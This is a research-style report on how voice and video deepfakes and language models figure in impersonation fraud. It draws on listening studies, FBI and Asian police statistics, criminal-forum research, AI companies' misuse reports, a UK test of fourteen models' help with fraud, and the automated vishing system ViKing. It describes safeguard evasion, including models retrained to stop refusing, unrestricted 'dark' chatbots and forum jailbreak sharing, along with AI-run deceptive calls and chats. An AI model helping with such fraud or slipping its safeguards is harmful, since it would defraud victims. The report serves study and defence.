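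The largest listening study, by Müller and Choong, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips. In a 2021 version of the game, with fakes from 13 systems, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at noticing fakes.

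This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the 2026 fakes came from older kinds of generator. Players recognised those 74.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for fakes from commercial services and systems built on language models. The game also revealed the answer after every clip, which gave players practice that fraud victims don't get.

Other results range widely. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% correctly. The 16 clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability. Hearing participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) detected 90.3% of audio-only fakes, but the study included only 31 such fakes. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect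 Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that many reported accuracies between 60% and 80%. They noted that the choice of generator alone could shift average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that people register more about synthetic speech than they can report. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 participants marked the synthetic parts of recordings. They detected fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance, but gave it different quality ratings from real speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without making them better at identifying the voices. If this is right, a victim's sense that something is off may be worth acting on, even if the victim can't explain it.

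A cloned voice may also be more convincing than a human impersonator. Sun and colleagues describe experiments with political speeches in which people found fakes harder to identify when the audio came from text-to-speech software than when it came from a voice actor. Political speeches are an unusual test, however, because listeners often know both the politician's voice and opinions.

Results for video vary just as much. Participants in *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) classified 65.64% of audiovisual clips correctly, while their average confidence was 77.60%. Warning them about typical flaws did not improve their accuracy but seemed to make them more confident. *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier studies in which detection ranged from about 20% for high-quality fake videos to over 80% for poorer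 ones. Tests with finished clips are more relevant to a recorded meeting like Arup's than to a live interview, where the viewer can ask the other person to move.

### Why a laboratory rate does not predict success on a phone call

In most experiments, people know they are listening for fakes. Malinka and colleagues tested 31 people in the Czech Republic who didn't know. They were told that the study was about voice messages and played a game over WhatsApp. A narrator sent each player five messages about different countries, and the player had to find the false statement in each. One of the five messages was a fake made with voice conversion to sound like the narrator.

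Nobody reacted to the fake message during the game. In a questionnaire afterwards about whether anything had seemed unusual, 13 people mentioned the message's poorer sound quality, but only one mentioned signs of a deepfake. Once the researchers revealed that one message was fake, 83.9% of participants identified it.

Experts had rated the fake's quality at only 3 out of 5, and about 42% of the participants worked in IT. They could hear the difference but had no reason to listen for it. The experiment used voice messages instead of a live call, and nobody stood to lose money. A request for a large payment might have made participants more alert.

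Distraction alone probably doesn't explain the result. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, and found that the task did not generally make their judgments worse. But these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and a simple memory task is not much like an urgent call from a boss.

Laboratory tests also contain far more fakes than daily life. In *Warning* (2023), a study in English and Mandarin, half the clips were deepfakes, and the researchers acknowledged that this differs from ordinary experience. If one in every thousand calls that seem to come from an employee's boss were fake, and the employee judged voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game, the employee would have a 71% chance of suspecting the fake call but would also suspect about 359 of the 999 genuine ones. Nobody could work while doubting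 so many genuine calls, so people must normally require much stronger evidence before they accuse a caller of being fake, and they will miss more fakes than they do in a game.

Fraud victims have some advantages over participants in experiments. Most experiments use strangers' voices, while a fraudster may imitate someone the victim speaks to every day. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), 102 people detected 37% of the fakes of a professor's voice, but the rate ranged from 27% to 63% across groups. The researchers suggested that some students did well because they knew the professor's voice. These students were also more motivated and worked with computers, so familiarity may not fully explain the result.

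A call also gives the victim more evidence to judge by than a test does. Barrington and colleagues used clips that averaged about five seconds. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted clips and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. The researchers could not separate the effects of spontaneity and length, but they suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This advice works best against cloning tools that read out text, because with voice conversion a real person supplies the hesitations and spontaneous phrasing.

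It is uncertain whether a phone line makes a cloned voice more or less convincing. Standard telephone audio keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, as *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026) explains, so much of the fine detail in a voice is lost. Tests in *RVCBench* (2026) found that compression and narrowband transmission remove acoustic information from cloned speech and make it less intelligible. A bad line could therefore hide a clone's flaws, and it gives the fraudster an excuse for anything that sounds odd, but it could also make the clone sound less like the person it imitates. An experiment described in Lancaster University's *Speech editions* examines the effect of the line by combining three levels of voice quality with three levels of line quality.

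Excuses of this kind seem to work. In interviews for *Hello, It's Me* (2021), one interviewer had a synthetic voice, and researchers told most participants that this interviewer was sick. No participant showed suspicion during the conversation. One said afterwards that the voice had seemed "pretty weird" but that they had trusted the interviewers. In four interviews without the excuse, participants were more sceptical when the researchers questioned them later.

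That participant noticed the flaw but carried on anyway, and a detection test would have counted noticing it as a success for the listener. Conversely, an accountant who is completely fooled by a cloned voice may still call the boss back on a known number, because the company requires it for every large payment.

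## How much impersonation fraud depends on these tools

A frightened person may pay a caller who sounds little like the relative he claims to be. This makes it hard to judge how far impersonation fraud depends on voice and video generators, and "depends on" can itself mean at least three things:

- Use: the fraudster used a generator.
- Necessity: the fraud would have failed without one.
- Scale: generators made the fraud cheaper, or made frauds of its kind more frequent.

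### Evidence of use, necessity and scale

To show that a fraudster cloned a voice, an investigator needs evidence such as a recording of the call that experts can test, a program on a seized computer, a payment to a voice-cloning company or a confession. The victim's word is weaker evidence, partly because a victim who later reads about deepfakes may decide that the voice was cloned when it was a person doing an impression.

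A recording of a fraud can't show whether it would have succeeded without a cloned voice or fake video. In a single case, the best evidence is usually how the victim reacted at each stage. The Arup employee doubted the first message but paid after the video meeting, so the fake video was plausibly necessary. That would be less plausible if he had agreed to pay before the meeting. Across many cases, researchers could compare how often similar victims paid fraudsters who used these tools and fraudsters who didn't.

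To show that these tools have affected the scale of impersonation fraud, researchers need to know what an attempt costs, how many attempts fraudsters make and how many succeed, both before and after the tools became available. They also have to account for other changes over the same period, such as new checks by banks.

A fraudster may use a voice-cloning tool in a call that could have succeeded without it. Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice from an online video and uses it to call his grandmother. Sobbing on a bad line, the caller says "Grandma, it's me", tells her he has crashed a car and needs bail money, and begs her not to tell his parents. She pays. But she might also have paid an actor who sobbed and blamed the line for how he sounded, as fraudsters did long before voice cloning.

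In an invented example, a gang's actors call 1,000 grandparents and 20 pay, while callers using voice-cloning software reach 1,000 similar grandparents and 30 pay. All 30 of the second group's thefts used the software. If everyone who would pay an actor would also pay a caller with a cloned voice, the software was necessary for only ten of those thefts, and it might be impossible to tell which ten. If the software also let the gang make 3,000 calls for the price of 1,000, the gang would steal from 90 people instead of 20. Actors making the same 3,000 calls would have fooled 60 of those 90, but the gang couldn't have afforded that many calls without the software.

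Cloning could also reduce the number of calls a fraudster makes, because each call requires a recording of a particular grandson and his grandmother's phone number. A fraudster who imitates a grandson without cloning can ring strangers and let them supply the name. Cloning therefore seems better suited to a few carefully chosen victims, unless software also does the research.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Establishing it requires evidence that a fraudster needed a generator or that the generator increased the scale of the fraud, not just proof that the fraudster used one. Most official figures cover only whether a generator was used.

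### The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, or 2.2% of about a million. They reported losses of $893 million, which is 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. The shares differ considerably by type of crime:

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses of that type |
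|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

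Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Some of it is impersonation fraud, since the FBI describes fake videos in which celebrities or chief executives endorse an investment. But the FBI also describes fraudsters using AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with possible investors, which they can do with a language model and without posing as a real person. The figures don't separate voice, video and text for this or any other type of crime.

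Three of the other types fit the definition of impersonation fraud better. In business email compromise, thieves typically pose as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments. In tech support fraud and government impersonation, they pose as support staff or government officials. Victims reported losing about $6.0 billion to these three types of fraud. Complaints that mention AI account for $57 million of that, or just under 1%.

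The FBI classifies calls from fake relatives as confidence and romance fraud. In its discussion of AI, it puts losses to these "distress" scams at over $5 million, but does not make clear whether that figure includes scams that used no cloned voice.

None of these shares measures how often criminals used AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported mentions artificial intelligence, which usually depends on what the victim noticed or suspected. Analysts review complaints where appropriate and add details such as the type of crime, but they mostly work from what people submit.

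The label can miss frauds in which a clone completely fooled the victim. It can also include frauds in which no criminal used AI. For example, a complaint about a bogus company that promised to trade shares with AI would mention AI. Such complaints probably fall mainly under investment fraud.

The FBI says the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud losses linked to AI and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap can't show that, because it would be the same if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

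The New York indictment is better evidence that the FBI's figures are too low. Prosecutors accuse that group of stealing $129 million, more than four times the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for business email compromise. The alleged thefts took place over more than a year and some of the victims were outside the United States, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But it would be surprising if one group had stolen so much more than the real national total for a year.

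The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. Its figures by type of crime, including the smaller types left out of the table above, add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million. That leaves 8,868 complaints and about $95 million not assigned to any type. Even if all the unassigned money belonged to the three types closest to impersonation fraud, complaints mentioning AI would account for only 2.5% of those types' losses.

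Victims who mentioned AI in business email compromise complaints reported losing about $224,000 on average, compared with $123,000 across all such complaints. AI tools may make these frauds more lucrative, but thieves may also save the tools for richer targets, and companies that lose more have more reason to investigate how it happened. In tech support fraud, victims who mentioned AI reported smaller losses than average, about $34,000 compared with $45,000.

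People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. Fraudsters may use AI on older people less often, or older people may be less likely to recognise it. The FBI did not apply the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

### Police counts in Hong Kong and Singapore

The Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. According to the Hong Kong Government, they had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024: the online loan applications, the Arup theft and the similar theft from a trading company. The police based their account of the two company thefts on an investigation, so it is stronger evidence that deepfakes were used than a victim's suspicion would be. But the Government defined deepfakes as falsified images made with deep learning, so the figures might leave out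 phone calls made in a cloned voice.

Lo (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that Hong Kong had 13,097 online frauds in the first five months of 2024, with losses of HK$2.2 billion. Only two were deepfake thefts, but they accounted for about HK$204 million, or 9% of the losses. Nearly all of that HK$204 million was stolen from Arup.

The police also counted 21 online clips that imitated officials or celebrities. Members of the public had reported 19 of them, but nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of one. The number of deepfakes in circulation can therefore be a poor guide to the number of thefts.

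The legislator who had asked for these figures cited an unnamed study that reportedly found that deepfake scams in Hong Kong rose tenfold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. The police recorded no deepfake fraud cases in the earlier quarter and one in the later one. Such growth figures often come from companies that sell fraud detection and count the suspicious attempts their software flags. Their totals can rise because a company gained customers or made its software more sensitive, and can include blocked attempts in which nothing was stolen. Without the underlying counts, these growth figures are little use for judging how much fraud depends on AI.

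Later cases have made the count of three out of date. Biometric Update's *Deepfake ring in Hong Kong busted for US$4.37M in romance investment scams* reported 31 arrests in one gang. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025) reported 32,142 frauds in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025. The largest was an impersonation fraud worth HK$145 million, in which thieves used a deepfake of someone the victim knew to redirect transfers of virtual assets. It accounted for 2.6% of all fraud losses in the period.

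Hong Kong does not record AI use for every type of crime. In July 2026 a legislator asked how many blackmail cases had involved AI-generated material. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* gave a total of 2,143 blackmail cases since January 2025 but did not give the number involving AI, because the police regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime.

Singapore's police classify frauds mainly by the fraudster's story and how they reached the victim. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* records 3,363 cases in which fraudsters posed as government officials, more than twice as many as in 2024, with losses of S$242.9 million. The category is the same whether the "official" used a cloned voice, put on an accent or sent a typed message.

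The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) comes slightly closer to counting cases that involve AI. Business email compromise cases rose from 156 in the first half of 2025 to 262 in the first half of 2026, and losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The police added "digital manipulation" to the methods they had listed for these frauds in 2025, but they did not say how many of the 262 cases involved it.

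If cheap voice cloning had a large effect anywhere, it should be on fake-friend calls, in which the caller poses as someone the victim knows. In Singapore, the number of these frauds fell significantly in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. The decline doesn't show that cloning is useless to the callers, because Singapore was also blocking far more suspicious calls, which could have hidden the effect of cloning.

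In 391 cases in the first half of 2026, fraudsters also posed as a friend by taking over someone's WhatsApp account and asking that person's contacts for money, often as an emergency loan. The requests came from the friend's real account, so the fraudsters didn't need to clone a voice.

Totals for all fraud don't show a general surge either. Cases fell by 27.6% in Singapore in 2025 and by 2.9% in Hong Kong, the first decline there since 2019 according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. In the United States, however, losses reported to the FBI rose by 26%. These totals include many frauds that don't involve impersonation, such as sales of goods that are never delivered, so they are only weak evidence about generators.

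### What criminals write on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what criminals write to one another. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched it for AI terms and product names, then kept the 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025.

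Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics, and a language model selected the rest for their relevance to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. A later sample extended the study to July 2026.

Voice cloning and text-to-speech were a small and fairly stable topic over the three years. Forum members' discussions of using cloned voices or deepfake video to deceive people were mostly about news reports. Some members wrote about using deepfakes to pass the identity checks that websites run on new accounts. The researchers found no real discussion of anyone succeeding at commercial fraud with a fake voice or video.

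They found much more practical experience in romance fraud and in selling fake sexual conversations, where people had used ready-made pictures and videos for years. Some members tried to use AI to handle more victims or customers at once. Others used it to make a smaller number of conversations more convincing, or to get fake profiles past identity checks.

One user, a seller, described replying to messages with voice notes in a voice cloned in real time. If people still had doubts, the user sent a fake "verification" photo and, in very specific cases, made a live deepfake video call. Nobody has checked this account. The person being portrayed was invented, so this is not impersonation fraud, but the same tools could imitate a real person.

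Generators did not make romance fraud an easy way to earn money. Forum members complained that victims had grown wary of automated conversations and that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for romance. Some fraudsters responded by offering fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price. If this is widespread, cheaper tools may increase the number of attempts but reduce the earnings from each.

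Hughes and colleagues found the largest effects in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. Language models can vary what a bot writes, which makes it harder for a platform to spot a pattern. In 2026 members also increasingly discussed phone farms, collections of mobile phones that help automated accounts pass as separate users. Bots like these could help a fraudster find and approach victims, but they don't imitate the voice of a particular relative or executive.

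Most of the adoption the researchers found was of mainstream, legitimate products rather than tools built for crime. From January 2026, for example, many forum members began using Claude for ordinary programming. The finding mainly concerns language models and coding, so it doesn't show that voice fraudsters prefer products from the same companies.

The study may also have missed discussions of voice and face software. Its published search terms include "AI", "GPT" and "generative" but not "deepfake", "face swap" or "voice cloning", so the search could have missed a thread that used only those words. The language model's selection also favoured coding.

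A more serious limit is that the forums are open to anyone. Hughes and colleagues suggest that only more professional groups may be committing corporate voice and video fraud. They argue that if AI tools were transforming cybercrime, sellers and guides would normally appear on the forums. This seems right for amateurs, but a gang that steals millions from companies has little reason to advertise its method. The group in the New York indictment could have operated for years without leaving any trace in CrimeBB.

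### Where criminals get generators

A fraudster can get a generator from a commercial service, from an open-weight model or from someone who sells services to criminals.

Commercial services require the least skill, but their providers can refuse suspicious requests, close accounts and keep records that police could later obtain. Most evidence that fraudsters use these services is indirect. The forum user with the live voice clone mentioned paying for software but did not name it. Hughes and colleagues also saw growing demand in 2026 for removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. Forum members trade chatbot accounts and ask for help evading bans, so closing an account may only delay them.

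Anyone can download an open-weight voice cloner that runs on a laptop, but there is little direct evidence that fraudsters do. Forum members share ways to make offline language models answer forbidden questions, but they find that these models are slower and worse than mainstream ones and need powerful hardware. Those drawbacks should matter less for voice cloning, which needs a far smaller model.

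The clearest example of a generator sold to wrongdoers involves harassment. In 2023, a forum seller offered fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $40 for 50. Customers needed no technical skill, and someone could sell cloned voices in the same way.

Many services of this kind may simply repackage a model from elsewhere. Sellers have advertised "dark" chatbots as purpose-built for crime, but people who said they had developed one admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, an older open-weight model. Hughes and colleagues also describe earlier research on 212 services that sold access to language models without their usual restrictions. All 212 relied on eight underlying services.

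Nobody can reliably estimate how much impersonation fraud uses tools from each source, because public records seldom name the generator, though some identify the kind of software. In a slide presentation, the Hong Kong Police Force (2025) described an investment fraud that used a text-to-image generator to create pictures of people and face-swapping software to alter them. This shows that the gang used specialised generators, but not whether a company could have stopped it.

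The FBI's label gives even less detail. Suppose three grandmothers each report that a caller used AI to imitate a grandson. One caller used a commercial voice service, another ran an open-weight model on a laptop, and the third was an actor using his own voice over a poor phone connection. The FBI would count all three complaints as AI-related.

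## What language models add to impersonation fraud

As well as faking a voice, a professional fraud gang has to research targets, write and translate messages, keep many conversations going and remember what it has told each victim. Language models can help with all of these tasks. The evidence comes largely from AI companies that caught criminals using their chatbots, and most of the gangs they describe ran romance or investment frauds. It therefore shows which tasks criminals give to language models better than it shows how many impersonation frauds involve them.

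### The writing and the office work

A thief who wants to pose as a company's finance director first has to learn which employees take instructions from that person. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked language models to map the hierarchies of large companies, especially in finance, internal security and human resources. One attacker tried to find out exactly which computer a target used, and asked for photographs of the target with it. Google connects this research with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access), but a thief planning a fake call from a finance director needs the same information about the hierarchy. The model mainly saves time, since a patient person could gather much of this from public web pages.

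Language models also help fraudsters develop a pretext and write the messages that support it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had lost to fraud. Its members posed as real and invented lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They asked ChatGPT to write replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer, and to draft confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. The agreements served the same purpose as the "secret transaction" in the Arup theft. The network also used OpenAI's models to make a fake bar association card, so general-purpose models produced part of the visual imitation as well as the text.

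A fraudulent message to a company's employee has to sound like that company. Google warned in February 2026 that attackers were using language models to copy the professional tone of a target organisation, according to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that most of fraudsters' requests were for basic tasks such as translation. One gang wrote an entire group chat in Chinese and translated it in a single block. Anyone who joined the WhatsApp group would see half a dozen fictitious investors discussing their trades.

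Language models could also help fraudsters impersonate people whose language they don't speak. Voice conversion keeps the performer's words, so a performer who speaks no Italian can't use it to impersonate an Italian lawyer. But a language model could translate each reply and a text-to-speech cloner could read it out in the lawyer's voice, if the victim tolerated the delay.

Fraudsters often pasted a target's message into ChatGPT and asked it to reply as the fake persona. The interviews in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* suggest that this is routine in Southeast Asian fraud compounds. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them described using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history.

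Some gangs have automated part of the conversation with their targets. OpenAI banned one that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent targets to Telegram, where automated replies and human operators continued the conversation. A "mentor", a person using ChatGPT, then pressed the targets for larger and larger payments.

The same gang used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on its victims. Each entry listed the staff assigned to a victim and a "kill" value, the amount the gang hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, some of whose members posed as police and demanded fines for invented crimes. The network used ChatGPT to record the debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines of its workers, some of whom may have been trafficked. Such records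 help a gang manage hundreds of targets, though they play no part in deceiving them. They would be much less useful to a few thieves targeting one finance department.

A language model might also help a fraudster operate a specialised generator. OpenAI banned accounts, probably in China, whose users asked for guidance on face-swapping software and drafted suspicious emails to American officials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions someone linked to an Iranian surveillance unit who used Claude to run a "voice-cloning propaganda factory" that copied three writers' voices. Neither case was a fraud, but a fraudster could get the same kind of help. The language model would supply instructions or code, and other software would presumably produce the sound and pictures.

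### A British test of fourteen models

Reports of misuse show what criminals ask language models for, but not how useful the answers are. Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to measure usefulness with scenarios about romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each crime, they wrote separate scenarios for a lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone criminal who could program, and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped design the scoring.

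Each test consisted of 12 prompts in a fixed order, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. The second prompt at each stage asked for more detail. The researchers worded every set of prompts in two ways, one openly criminal. They tested five Claude models, two OpenAI models, two versions of Grok, four Mistral models and one Llama model, many at several settings, and collected 20,088 responses.

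Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave each response two scores from 1 to 6. One measured whether a criminal could use the material as it stood, and the other measured how far the information went beyond a web search. The results were as follows, with the middle row calculated from the other two:

| Score | Usable material | Share of responses | Information | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
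| 1–2 | Refusal or generic advice | 88.5% | Refusal, or no better than a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | A draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a tool that does the task | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find facts | 7.5% |

The researchers concluded that the models gave limited help. This conclusion is fair for usable material, but about a third of responses did better than a basic search at finding or organising information. The size of this advantage is uncertain because nobody ran the searches. Instead, experts judged what a search would have found, and the grading model applied their standard.

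The choice of model affected scores for usable material more than anything else the researchers varied, while the criminal's skills had very little effect. For requests with the less openly criminal wording, average scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that someone had retrained to stop refusing requests. One of the two retrained models supplied a realistic backstory for a dating profile when asked.

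Larger and newer models did not generally give more help. This suggests that writing for a fraud takes little capability by current standards, and that a model's safeguards matter more than how capable it is. Models gave more help with impersonating a chief executive than with the other two crimes, perhaps because a request for an urgent email from the boss looks much like ordinary office work. Even so, average scores for that crime were below 2 when the wording was openly criminal.

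The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, attributes the most helpful responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The full results don't seem to support this. The two retrained models supplied only about one response in fifteen, because the researchers tested many of the other models at several settings. Although 22.5% of the retrained models' responses were ready to use, these can account for only about a quarter of all ready-to-use responses. Mistral Medium, which was not one of the retrained models, had the highest average score for information. Models with intact safeguards refused far more often but still produced some usable material.

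The test probably understates what a determined criminal could get from a language model now. The researchers made only simple attempts to overcome safeguards, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. They also asked a fixed series of questions instead of giving a model the tools to carry out a fraud. Very few responses scored 5 or 6, which required building a tool that could do the work, and the researchers attributed this to the limits of models at the time. Models have since become more capable. Anthropic's 2026 report describes groups of AI agents that carried out most of the steps in real cyberattacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

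A more basic limit is that the test covered only text. In an Arup-style fraud, that would include advice on whom to approach, the opening message about a secret transaction and the payment instructions sent after the meeting. The test would not cover making the voices and faces for the fake meeting, or whether the meeting would convince anyone. In the Arup case, the meeting seems to have persuaded the employee after the opening message left him suspicious.

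### Automated calls and chats

In voice phishing, or "vishing", the caller has to decide what to say while the victim waits. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system built to do this without a human caller.

ViKing connected several commercial services. Google's speech recognition turned the other person's words into text. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote a reply based on that text, its instructions and the conversation so far. Software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, then spoke the reply over the phone. Some general-purpose models can now both write and speak replies, but ViKing shows that a caller doesn't need such a model.

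The researchers recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a file of company information, some of it confidential. Each person took three calls without being told that the callers were machines. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the caller posed as an IT specialist who wanted the secretary's password, a human resources officer who wanted a social security number, or the head of a partner company who wanted the chief executive's direct phone number.

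The system got the information from 124 people, or 52%. It did best with the phone number, which 49 of 80 people gave away, and worst with the password, which 35 of 80 gave. Warnings reduced disclosure. Of the 60 people told only to act professionally, 46 disclosed the information, compared with 20 of the 60 who had heard that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone. Of the people who didn't disclose anything, 48 put the caller off, much as companies train staff to do, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague.

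After the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some may have thought so only in hindsight. But if most noticed during the call, many disclosed the information to a caller they believed was a machine, so a lifelike voice was not essential. Participants who found the voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose the information.

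Delays were one of the system's weaknesses. In a quarter of calls, the average silence before a reply was longer than 2.1 seconds, and the software sometimes interrupted people who had only paused. The recorded openings that fooled listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment had no such gaps between question and answer.

The 52% figure can't be applied directly to real fraud. The participants had nothing to lose and were playing someone whose job was to be helpful. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the software did better or worse than a person reading the same script. ViKing also used stock voices, so it posed as people with particular jobs rather than people the participants knew. A fraudster who poses as a bank's security desk can use a stock voice too, but one who poses as a victim's boss may need a cloned voice.

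*Love, Lies, and Language Models* compared an automated agent with people, but only in text. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they thought were human. One was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%), though the sample was small. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it most of their messages.

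The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced fraudsters might have done better. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The result is good evidence that software can keep up a false identity for a week, but much weaker evidence that it outperforms a professional. The false identity was also an invented friend, whereas posing as a victim's real boss requires knowing what the boss knows as well as conversing fluently.

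### What each company can see

OpenAI can read what a fraudster types into ChatGPT, but it usually can't see whether the fraudster sent the resulting message or whether anyone paid. It bases its estimates of a gang's victims and income mainly on the gang's own prompts, and warns that it can't verify those estimates. It began investigating the network that posed as police only after a lead from WhatsApp.

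Meta, which owns WhatsApp, sees fraudsters' accounts and advertisements, and may recognise a suspicious account without knowing which model wrote its posts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes fraudsters using AI to invent personas and write in several languages. One network used it to pass as qualified locals in fake adverts for pets. In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam adverts and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres, but it did not report how many involved AI (Meta, 2026).

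Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases, which included a network of fake dating apps, as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Its 2025 report included automated profiling of victims, synthetic identities and a romance scam bot. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot ran on Telegram, advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" for writing emotionally intelligent messages, and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure doesn't measure how many users were fraudsters or how many people were defrauded.

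Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most powerful model lines. The criminals and spies used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which matters for rules aimed at the most capable models. Stricter safeguards or limited access may have kept them away from the stronger models, but the fraudsters among them may not have needed anything better.

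AI companies probably miss a good deal of fraud even on their own products, because the text looks innocent, like a message asking how someone's day went. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, on romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters flagged any of them. When a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company sees the prompts.

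These blind spots make it impossible to rank the models by how much fraud they support. OpenAI publishes many fraud cases partly because ChatGPT is widely used and partly because the company looks for them. It warns that criminals may use several models in one operation. Its estimate that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to commit them has the same weakness, because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises.

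### Whether cheaper labour changes the crime

A sceptic could argue that language models add little, because fraudsters could get the same writing from open-weight models or from people. The British test supports the point about open weights, since a small retrained model gave the most usable material. Fraudsters shut out of every major company's chatbots could switch to something similar, with some loss of convenience and quality. The forum users who complained about slow offline models evidently care about both, but few frauds need elegant prose.

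The evidence that scammers can rely on human workers instead is just as strong. Fraud compounds used playbooks and scripts before they had chatbots, and the lawyer's script in the New York case was handwritten. Insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model's output.

Automation could make fraud worse without doing anything new. OpenAI found that the fraud gangs it banned in 2025 used AI primarily as a "scaling and efficiency tool". In one division of a scam compound, which had about 300 people, 87% of the staff spent their time finding targets and building trust, mostly through scripted text. Software that took over this work could hold many conversations at once in languages the staff don't speak. Gangs would also need fewer buildings, so police would have fewer places to raid.

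In tests by Figueiredo and colleagues, an average fraudulent call by ViKing lasted 109 seconds and cost about 39 cents, or roughly $13 for each hour of talking. The voice generator accounted for 72% of that, while the language model cost only about $2 an hour. At 2024 prices, then, an automated caller was not cheap compared with forced labour, mostly because of the voice generator. But it could make many calls at once, and a successful one cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the researchers had warned the participants. Cheaper speech generation would reduce the total cost more than a cheaper language model would.

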